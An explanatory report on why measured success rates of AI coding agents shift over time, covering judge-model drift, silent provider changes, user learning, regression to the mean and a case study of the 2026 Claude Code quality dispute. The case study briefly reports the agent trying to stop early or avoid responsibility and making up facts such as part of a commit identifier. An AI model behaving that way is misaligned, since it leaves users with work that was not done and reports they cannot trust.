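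Programmers who work on private company code are the largest group missing from these collections. Companies study such sessions but rarely release them. According to *AgentLogs*, Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations but published only totals and averages. Slinko and colleagues likewise report only anonymous summaries of the JetBrains sessions.

Those summaries are enough to show that the collections aren't interchangeable. Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to longer sessions from JetBrains, *SWE-chat*, SpecStory and DataClaw (a collection of donated sessions) and found a different mix of tasks in each. In the JetBrains sessions, bug fixes and new features made up 44.8% of messages, compared with 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. Before comparing its success rate with one from a public collection, a team should therefore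 standardise both to its own mix of tasks.

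## When the way of measuring changes

A success rate can change because the scoring changed, even if the agent and the task mix stayed the same. Measurement drift is a change over time in how outcomes are recorded or scored, separate from any change in the outcomes themselves. In a well-known case from school testing, reading scores fell steeply between 1984 and 1986 for some pupils in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks American schoolchildren. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that an expert panel had concluded, with one member dissenting, that changes to the test explained the drop and that achievement had not really declined. Zwick (1992) describes those changes as only part of the cause.

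### A fall caused by a new judge

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks in March and 1,000 in May, and succeeds on 70% in each month. In March, the team's judge model has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. In April, the team switches to a judge with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.85.

| | March, old judge | May, new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge passes | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
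| Real failures that the judge passes | 120 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
| Reported success rate | 78.5% | 71.0% |

The reported rate falls by 7.5 points because the better judge catches 75 more failures. A team that forgot about the switch might blame a new instruction file and remove it. The switch could also hide progress. If the agent's true success rate had risen to 79% in May, the reported rate under the new judge would have been about 78%, and the team would have seen no improvement.

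Adding 7.5 points to every later score would not solve the problem, because the gap depends on how many tasks fail. It equals the share of tasks that fail multiplied by the change in specificity (0.30 × 0.25 here), so it would be 12.5 points on hard tasks that fail half the time and 2.5 points on easy tasks that fail 10% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 70% in both months if the team uses each judge's own error rates. If the team uses the old judge's rates for May, it gives 56%, which almost doubles the false drop.

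### New models, silent updates and edited prompts

Real judge replacements can have much larger effects. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked twenty models to review the same small set of conference submissions under the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of them above the acceptance line, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% above it. Running each version again changed its verdict on only one paper. On another 57 papers, the two versions produced similar rankings (a correlation of 0.73), but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. An analyst who checks only whether two judges rank work similarly can therefore miss a large difference in how strict they are.

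A newer judge model may score higher or lower than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian school essays. Three of the newer models gave lower scores and two gave higher ones. The largest shift was a drop of 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A school that switched between those two models from one year group to the next would have seen scores fall steeply even if the writing was just as good.

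A new judge may also be worse at telling good work from bad. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific rationale for each one. It had no such problem with code reviews, so a judge that works on one kind of material needs testing again on another. Zhang and Yang match the remedy to the kind of change:

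- If the scores shift but the ranking holds, the analyst can calibrate one judge's scores to the other's.
- If the ranking changes, the analyst has to rescore the old items.
- If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the analyst should not use it.

They estimate that about 200 judge calls on a varied set of test items are enough to tell which of these has happened. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the analyst should compare the judges task by task, because two judges can have the same pass rate but pass different tasks.

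Sometimes the provider updates the model behind a general name without telling anyone. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) detects this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The items never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. The usual alternative, a significance test repeated after every new score, flagged a change in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. A team can limit false alarms by checking its anchors on a few dates chosen in advance or by using a test designed for continuous checking.

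Small edits to the scoring prompt can also change the results. Guo's instructions included a sentence telling the judge that most submissions are not accepted and that it should neither inflate nor deflate scores. Removing that sentence raised the acceptance rates of four models by 8 to 21 points. Replacing the long system prompt of the judge's own harness with a single line cut Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57% but did not change any of Opus 5.5's ratings.

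The grading procedure can have a similar effect. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a system that graded oral-style exams turn by turn gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A different model that read each transcript as a whole gave it to only two. The researchers then had the original model grade whole transcripts and found that the difference came from the procedure, not the choice of model.

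### Human graders change their criteria

Human labels can drift as well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people change their standards as they grade more outputs. The researchers watched nine experienced practitioners build tests for a program that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, or reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of them also knowingly gave bad grades to acceptable outputs to stay consistent with earlier grades.

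Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. This is a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons, since a new agent makes new kinds of mistake. Suppose a reviewer labels the March transcripts first and passes any bug fix that works. In the May transcripts, she notices that the new agent often leaves duplicate code behind, and she starts failing fixes for it. If the March fixes also contained duplicate code, the agent will seem to have become worse. She needs to regrade the March transcripts under the new rule. If the team adds the rule to a judge model's prompt, the judge model needs to regrade them too.

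Later evidence suggests that training can keep different graders close together. On four sets of American school essays, Sunkavalli found that the average scores of two trained human raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the averages of eleven judge models spanned 15% to 33% of it. This compares raters with each other, so it doesn't show whether each person's standards stayed constant over time. Without that training, a change of grader can look like a change in the agent. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, two researchers graded the same ten exams, and the one who had written the grading rules was stricter.

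### Changes in what the log stores

Some drift begins in the logs, before anyone scores a task. A new log format can break a parser, as with the reasoning blocks that appeared and disappeared between versions of Claude Code. A harness can also stop storing a field while the agent continues the work that the field recorded. Suppose a team counts a task as a verified success only if the transcript contains a passing test result, and 60% of tasks qualify in March. In April, a harness update starts cutting long tool outputs short, which removes the final line showing the pass from a third of those results. The verified success rate falls to 40%, although the agent runs the same tests and passes them as often as before.

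Adding a detector after logging has begun causes the opposite error. If a team writes a script in March that counts how often the agent stops early, the chart will show many early stops in April and none in February, because nobody was counting them yet. If the team has kept its transcripts, it can run the script on February's sessions. Otherwise, it should leave February blank rather than show zero. Both hidden reasoning and a detector for stop phrases complicate the Claude Code case examined later.

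A simple check is to plot, for each week, the share of rows in which each field has a value. If a field's share drops from 98% to 60% in the week of a harness update, that suggests a problem with the log. The analyst should then use only evidence that exists in every period, even if this means ignoring useful fields that were logged only in a later period.

### When the judge stays the same but the agent changes

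An unchanged judge can also become less accurate, as in the earlier example of a new model with more persuasive closing messages. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) separates two situations. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new agents, it only shrinks the measured difference between them. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8.5. If its accuracy differs between the agents, it can create an apparent gain, or hide or reverse a real one.

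*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured how much judges' accuracy differs between agent versions. The study used solutions to 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 35 versions of one coding agent, most of them running different models. Three judges with fixed prompts decided whether each solution worked, and the benchmark's tests provided the reference answer. On the same tasks, the judges wrongly passed failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands.

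This bias can exaggerate upgrades. One combined change of harness and settings left the share of tasks passing the tests almost unchanged (−0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4), but scores from two of the judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. The judges were still useful for broad rankings of the 35 agents, and most of their errors came in comparing versions of similar quality, which is the comparison most teams want to make. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

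The tests are also imperfect, so some of the "failed" solutions that the judges passed may have been correct. If stronger agents produce more of these wrongly failed solutions, the true bias is smaller than the measured one.

It is less clear that persuasive wording causes the problem. Advani found that judges scored customer-service conversations 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used confident language, whether or not it had succeeded. But when Jiapeng Li randomly varied whether judges saw a coding agent's closing message, seeing it had no detectable effect on how often they passed failed solutions. A judge of coding work can inspect the solution itself, so it may rely less on the agent's account. The problem may instead arise because wrong solutions from strong agents look more like right ones.

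Longer transcripts can instead lower scores. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of transcripts but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length alone may not be the cause, because the longest transcripts may have differed in other ways. One judge recognised 88% of successes in the shortest transcripts and 36% in the longest. If an agent started working for longer, so that the share of long transcripts among its successes rose from 20% to 40% and the rest were short, this judge's sensitivity would fall from 0.78 to 0.68. With a true success rate of 70%, the reported rate would fall by about 7 points.

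Judges also differ in whether they prefer long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a clear preference for longer answers in three models and a slight preference for shorter ones in Claude, while *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on one test. An analyst can't assume the direction of this bias and has to measure it on the team's own transcripts.

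### Keeping scores comparable

The team should pin the judge to a dated model version instead of a general name, and store its prompt, settings and harness version with every score. This won't work forever, because providers retire models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Running an open-weight judge avoids this problem, but keeping any judge for years has drawbacks too. Ho describes the same tension in school testing, where changing the measure weakens the evidence about progress, but keeping it weakens the evidence about what pupils are learning now. A judge that passes 40% of failures is worth replacing, as long as the team can connect the old scores to the new ones.

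If a team changes how it measures results, it needs the raw transcripts of earlier runs. It can't tell from a stored verdict of "pass" what a different judge would have decided, but it can score the task again using the transcript and the final state of the work.

The best way to compare two periods is to score both in one batch. The analyst removes dates, model names and version numbers, puts the transcripts in random order, and scores them all with the same judge and prompt. In the example above, the new judge would give 71% for both March and May, so the false drop would disappear. Human graders should work the same way. They may still guess the period from the agent's style, but random order spreads any change in their criteria across both periods.

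If rescoring everything costs too much, the team can have the old and new judges score the same random sample of transcripts. NAEP scorers similarly regrade responses from earlier years to check that standards have stayed the same. Suppose the old judge passes 157 of 200 transcripts and the new one passes 142, with 18 passing only under the old judge and 3 only under the new one. The new judge's pass rate is then 7.5 points lower, with a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. If each judge scored a separate sample of 200, the interval would be about ±8.5 points, because the tasks would differ as well as the judges. The sample should include transcripts from both periods, and someone should read the 21 disagreements to see which judge was right.

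The sample size depends on the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than scores, so they need larger samples. The team has to score the sample with both versions before the old judge becomes unavailable.

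The team still needs fresh human labels from each period, because neither batch scoring nor an anchor set shows whether the judge makes different errors on a new agent's work. Ameur and colleagues compared four agents in a partly simulated test. Correcting all four agents' scores with one set of error rates produced biases of up to 24.5 points, while random human checks of each agent's work kept the bias below 0.3 points, though individual estimates still varied by chance. With each new batch, graders should also relabel some transcripts from earlier periods without seeing the old labels, to show whether the graders' standards have changed.

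Finally, the team should mark and date every change of judge, prompt, grader, log format and detector on the chart. Where scores before and after a change aren't comparable, the team should break the line and plot the results of any overlap sample on both sides of the gap. It also helps to make these changes at a different time from the intervention. If a new judge and a new instruction file are introduced on the same day, and nobody has kept the old transcripts, the team can't separate their effects.

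## Changes in models, tools and users between two periods

Even if a team scores transcripts from March and May with the same judge, it can credit an instruction file with an improvement that had other causes. Between the two periods, the provider may have changed the model, the harness may have updated itself, and users have had two more months of practice. Unlike measurement drift, these changes actually affect how often tasks succeed, and the log records only some of them.

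### The same model name, different behaviour

The best-known early example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on identical tasks. One test was to identify whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

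A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On 500 composite numbers, the pattern reversed, because the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Testing only primes therefore made a change in the model's usual answer look like a large drop in accuracy.

The revised study by Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. Its result may differ from the critique's because the two used different composites. The critique left out numbers with small factors, while the revised study included easy ones such as 16,450, which the March version got right. The June version also skipped the step-by-step reasoning the prompt asked for, and the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

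The coding test is closer to what happens in an agent log. GPT-4 wrote solutions to 50 easy programming problems, and a website ran them:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed exactly as GPT-4 wrote them | 52% | 10% |
| Solutions that passed after removing any text around the code | 52% | 70% |

The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the website could not run it. After the update, a team's success rate would have fallen by 42 points if its harness left the marks in, but risen by 18 points if the harness stripped them, although with 50 problems some of that rise could be luck.

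The critique distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Users experience only the behaviour, so the failures in the second team's log are real. But the distinction matters for the remedy, because that team needs a small fix to its harness and has no reason to go back to the old model.

The same update helped a simple agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often failed to follow the reply format the harness required. An update's effect therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, so one team's results may not hold for another.

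### Three serving faults in 2025

A provider can also break a model without changing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run Claude:

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fixed on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
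| Stray Thai or Chinese characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September (28 August for Opus) |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later requests tended to go to the same server, so one developer could be affected repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. This clustering makes ordinary margins of error too narrow, because they are calculated as if tasks were independent.

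Suppose a team using Sonnet 4 introduced a new instruction file on 4 September. The faulty period covered most of the two weeks before that date, and the repairs were in place for most of the two weeks after it. In a before-and-after comparison, the improvement from Anthropic's fixes would appear to come from the file, and the model's name in the transcripts would not change.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults had little effect on Google Cloud's service, and misrouting on Amazon's service peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Task records should therefore include which company's service ran the model. Claude Code had further faults in March and April 2026, which overlap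 with the case examined later.

### How often providers make silent changes

Anthropic eventually explained its faults, but many changes are never announced. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses through which programs reach a model) from ten providers. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested a single token, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a large shift in their averages suggests that something in the system has changed.

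Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at the hosting company Fireworks and zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply.

The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether answers got better or worse. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which was probably a superficial change. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them and demonstrates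 it on 131 endpoints.

Changes to a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) also matter. In three incidents in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran publicly with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

### What users learn

Users change more gradually than software, and no release notes record the changes. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code suggests how much such changes could matter. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and rated, on a five-point scale, how expert the user seemed at that task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

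The verified success rates given earlier (15% for novices, 28–33% for people rated intermediate or above) come from comparing sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, by people in the same broad occupation group. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

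If expertise causes the 13-point gap in verified success between novice and intermediate sessions, a team that moves a fifth of its sessions from novice to intermediate would gain about 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 points without any change to the agent. But part of the gap may come from how expertise was rated. Sonnet judged it partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes badly can make its user look like a novice. The study also compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone's results improved with practice.

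Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic's estimate of what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by roughly 25% on average. The estimate rose within most kinds of work, including by 43% for building new software, so the change in the mix of work doesn't explain the increase.

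A before-and-after comparison over these months would need to standardise for the task mix. Using the estimated value of the work to measure its difficulty is risky, because a model that gets more done per session could raise that value even if users made the same requests.

### Learning or leaving

*Learning curves*, the Anthropic study of chatbot conversations, looks at experience more directly. Its longer-term users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer ones after adjusting for the task, the model, the country and the type of use. Because all the conversations come from the same week, the experienced users didn't benefit from a later model. But some of the gap may exist because people who got poor results stopped using the chatbot.

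The success rate can rise by the same amount between two periods because users learn or because less successful users leave. In an invented example, 100 people start using an agent, and each brings the same number of tasks every month. In the first case, everyone's success rate rises by 5 points. In the second, half of them succeed on 80% of their tasks throughout and the other half on 50%, and 25 people from the less successful half leave. The overall success rate rises by 5 points in both cases, going from 65% to 70% in the second.

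| | Everyone learns | Nobody learns, 25 people leave |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in month 1 | 65% | 65% |
| Success rate in month 6 | 70% | 70% |
| Month 1 rate of the people still present in month 6 | 65% | 70% |
| Improvement among those people | 5 points | 0 points |

The last two rows distinguish between the explanations, and a team can calculate them from its own log if the task records identify the user. The team should compare the recent results of each person who still uses the agent with that person's early ones. Some of any improvement may still come from a better agent, so it helps to compare people in their first month now with people who were in their first month half a year ago. Later adopters may differ from early ones, which would make this second comparison less reliable. Anthropic found that newer Claude users brought more casual, personal requests.

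### More sessions at once, and less checking

Experienced users often run several agents in parallel, which can lower their success rate even as they get more done. Suppose a developer supervising one agent attempts six tasks a day and succeeds on 80%, for an average of 4.8 successes. With three agents, she attempts twelve tasks, notices mistakes later, and succeeds on 65%, for an average of 7.8. The analyst should look at both the success rate and the number of successes, and at how many sessions were open when each task began.

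When users check less of an agent's work, a success rate that counts silence as success can rise even if the agent hasn't improved. If an agent fails 30 of 100 tasks and the user checks everything, she objects 30 times and the measured rate is 70%. If she checks only half the tasks, chosen at random, she objects about 15 times and the rate rises to about 85%. Inspecting a random sample of the tasks without objections from each period would reveal the unreported failures.

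Whether to adjust for changes in user behavior depends on what caused them. If users would have learned to write better requests even without the new model, their learning is a confounder. If they started running three agents at once because the new model needed less supervision, the extra output is part of the model's effect, and adjusting for the number of sessions would remove it. A team deciding whether to keep the model probably wants to count that output.

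### The recovery after a bad week

Even if nothing changes, results vary by chance, and people tend to act when they are unusually bad. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 70% and a team gives it 20 tasks a week. In an average week 14 succeed. The chance of 10 or fewer, a rate of 50% or worse, is about 4.8%. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one such week is:

1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁶ ≈ 72%

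So the team will probably have an alarming week within half a year. If it rewrites its instruction file that Friday, the following week has a 95% chance of being above 50%, whatever the new file contains. This is regression to the mean, one of the threats to validity that Campbell and Stanley list.

The false gain depends on what the team compares the later weeks with. In this example, the average success rate in a week at or below 50% is 47.5%, and the average in all other weeks is 71.1%:

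| Baseline | Its average success rate | Average false gain |
|---|---|---|
| The bad week alone | 47.5% | 22 points |
| The last four weeks, including the bad one | 65.2% | 5 points |
| The last twelve weeks, including the bad one | 69.2% | 1 point |

A long baseline removes most of the bias, but it gives other things more time to change. Before rewriting the instructions, the team can also replay the failed tasks with the old ones. If many now succeed, the failures were probably due to bad luck or a temporary fault, not the instructions. The team can avoid the bias altogether by choosing the date of a change in advance.

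The same arithmetic makes complaints hard to interpret. Among 1,000 teams like this one, about 48 would have such a week at any given time, and those teams are the most likely to post about it. In early August 2025, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first user reports from normal variation in feedback. Those reports turned out to have merit, so complaints are a good reason to run a test.

### Fixed test tasks

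A team can run a small set of fixed test tasks at regular intervals. The users and the task mix stay constant, so if the grading does too, a lasting change in the results must come from the model, the harness or the servers. Several public trackers now do this for Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company Marginlab built one in response to the September 2025 faults. The tracker runs 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro every day and combines the results by week and month.

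The table gives the change Marginlab requires before calling a result statistically significant. The last column is calculated from those thresholds, because a real drop equal to the threshold would count as significant only about half the time.

| Results | Change needed for significance | Real drop it would catch about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 20 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 7 points |
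| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 3 points |

Even if nothing changed, the daily figure would cross its threshold in one direction or the other on about 18 days a year. The monthly figure is much more precise, but it comes from the same 50 tasks, so it can miss a problem that affects only other kinds of work.

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) screened 2,336 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions by asking Opus 5.5 each one four times. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, which makes those questions poor at detecting small changes. Its tracker, LiveNerf, uses 78 questions with mixed results, plus 12 as a control. A few tasks that the agent always solves are still worth including in a team's own tests, because a sudden failure on one of them suggests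 a fault.

LiveNerf measured accuracy of 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. It could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more between ten-day periods, so these results rule out a large lasting decline on the panel but not a small one.

NinjaHawk also made changes to test whether the tracker would detect them. Reducing the model's reasoning effort from high to low cut its output by 62%, while accuracy fell by 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.5. An unannounced change to a default might therefore show up in output length before it shows up in accuracy. Length is only a warning sign, since a better model may need fewer words. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 cut output by about 23%, but the difference in accuracy was too uncertain to tell the two models apart.

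Trackers also need maintenance. An audit of 80 LiveNerf questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk kept the scored set unchanged, published the problems and checked how much they affected the result. Auditing the tasks before the first run would be better. *Did They Nerf Claude?*, which asks 50 science questions twice a day, removed 27 runs from its history. Six had used a different number of questions, and the other 21 had hit usage limits or server failures. A team shouldn't score an unfinished run as a wrong answer, but it should count server failures separately instead of deleting them, because they also affect users.

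A small team could pick 20 tasks from its log that it can restore to their starting state and check with a program. Running each task three times a week gives 240 results in four weeks. At a success rate of 70%, the difference in success rate between two four-week periods has a margin of error of about ±8 points, or somewhat less because both periods use the same tasks. The team would detect a serious fault but not a 3-point effect.

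The instruction file used in these tests should stay the same, so that the team's own edits don't affect the results. If the budget allows, the team can run the tests on both a fixed version of the harness and the current one. A drop in scores on both versions suggests a change in the model or the servers, while a drop on only the current version suggests that a harness update is responsible.

### A dated change log

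The team also needs a record of what changed and when. An invented example:

| Date of change | Date noticed | Change | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 3 March | Harness updated itself | Everyone |
| 10 March | 10 March | New instruction file | One project |
| 12 March | 20 March | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Anyone who hadn't chosen a setting |
| 16 March | 16 March | Two new developers joined | Their tasks only |
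| 24–26 March | 9 April | Provider reported a serving fault | An unknown share of requests |

The two date columns are needed because teams often learn of a change after it happens. The first of the 2025 faults began on 5 August, but Anthropic didn't publish its account until September. Before analysing a period, someone should check providers' release notes and incident reports and add any changes the team missed. A script can add new model names, harness versions and settings from the task records.

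People should log each change whether or not results have changed. If they look for causes only after a bad week, they'll nearly always find a change to blame, because this team has one almost every week. They can use the log to see which changes could explain a difference, but not to measure how much each one contributed.

The team should make one change at a time where it can. It can pin the model to a dated version, turn off automatic harness updates during the comparison, and set the reasoning effort explicitly. The team can't control when a provider's faults occur, and pinning the model did not protect users from those in August 2025.

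Making one change at a time is also slow. With 20 tasks a week, a team would need about 15 weeks before a change and 15 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%. For a rise from 70% to 73%, it would need more than three years on each side. At the average rate of silent changes Chauvin and colleagues found, a single endpoint has about a 39% chance of changing at least once within the 30 weeks. A small team that wants to know whether its instruction file helps will usually learn more by running the old and new files on the same tasks in the same week.

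## A case examined: the Claude Code session logs of early 2026

A public dispute over Claude Code in spring 2026 involved most of these problems. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker, calling the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. Her evidence came from the session files of Ben Vanik, who works with her on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI models. Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that three of its own changes had made Claude Code worse for some users. The faults it described mostly came after the decline in Vanik's logs, so the announcement does not prove that the analysis was right.

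### What the logs seemed to show

Vanik posted the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It divides most of that time into three periods:

| | Good (30 January–12 February) | Transition (13 February–7 March) | Degraded (8–23 March) |
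|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Approximate number of edits | 1,160 | 14,400 | 14,900 |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. For example, in the good period, the 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of all edits, so the total was about 1,160.

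The report also estimates that the median thinking block had shrunk 67% by late February, from about 2,200 characters to 720. A script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point" flagged the agent for trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before.

In early March, Claude Code also stopped storing the text of the model's thinking. The share of thinking blocks with hidden text rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March, and was 100% from 12 March. The report says this change "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality.

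### Two replies from Anthropic

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April that hiding the text affected only the display and did not reduce the model's thinking. He named two other changes that did affect it. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think instead of having a fixed budget. On 3 March, the default effort level fell to medium. Users could reverse either change in their settings.

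Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had stopped the agent from defaulting to the easiest path. In the Hacker News discussion of the complaint, Vanik wrote that the problem persisted with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off.

A few hours after his first reply, Cherny looked at five transcripts from another user, whose sessions all ran at high effort. The agent had done no thinking on the turns where it made up facts, such as part of a commit identifier, while the turns with deep thinking were correct. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after chart because the user and the effort setting stayed the same, although the turns may have differed in other ways. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user tried this and still got poor results, but another user said that turning it off at maximum effort restored the earlier performance.

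On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three faults:

| Fault | Began | Ended | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default effort level went from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Those where the user had not chosen a level |
| A bug kept discarding the model's earlier thinking | 26 March | 10 April | Those left idle for more than an hour |
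| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Those on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic dates the first change a day later than Cherny does. The second was meant to save money by clearing the old thinking once when someone returned to a session after an hour. Instead, Claude Code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. One of Anthropic's evaluations later showed that this lowered scores by 3%.

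Anthropic's list of faults does not include adaptive thinking.

### The dates side by side

The report gives reads per edit for each week, which makes it possible to compare the decline with the known changes:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Known changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | None (the log starts on 30 January) |
| 2 February | 6.3 | None |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking arrives with Opus 4.6 |
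| 16 February | 2.8 | None |
| 23 February | 3.2 | None |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls, thinking text starts to disappear, Vanik runs more sessions at once |
| 9 March | 2.2 | The last thinking text disappears |
| 16 March | 1.7 | None |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The bug that discards earlier thinking begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | None (the log ends on 1 April) |

Hiding the thinking text can't explain the decline, because reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, when all the text was still visible. Thinking blocks had an estimated length of about 560 characters on 1–5 March, before most of the text was hidden, and about 600 once all of it was. These figures fit Cherny's statement that only the display changed.

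Anthropic's three faults can't explain most of the fall in the ratio either. The first began when the ratio was already around 3, so at most it contributed to the later fall towards 2. If Vanik had already set his effort level to maximum by then, the new default would not have affected him. The second fault overlaps with only the last week of the log, and the third began two weeks after the log ended.

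Lower effort could plausibly cause this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user. FutureSearch, a company that tested Opus 4.6, found that the model made fewer tool calls and cross-checked less at lower effort. But the effort setting changed about two weeks after the ratio dropped below 3.

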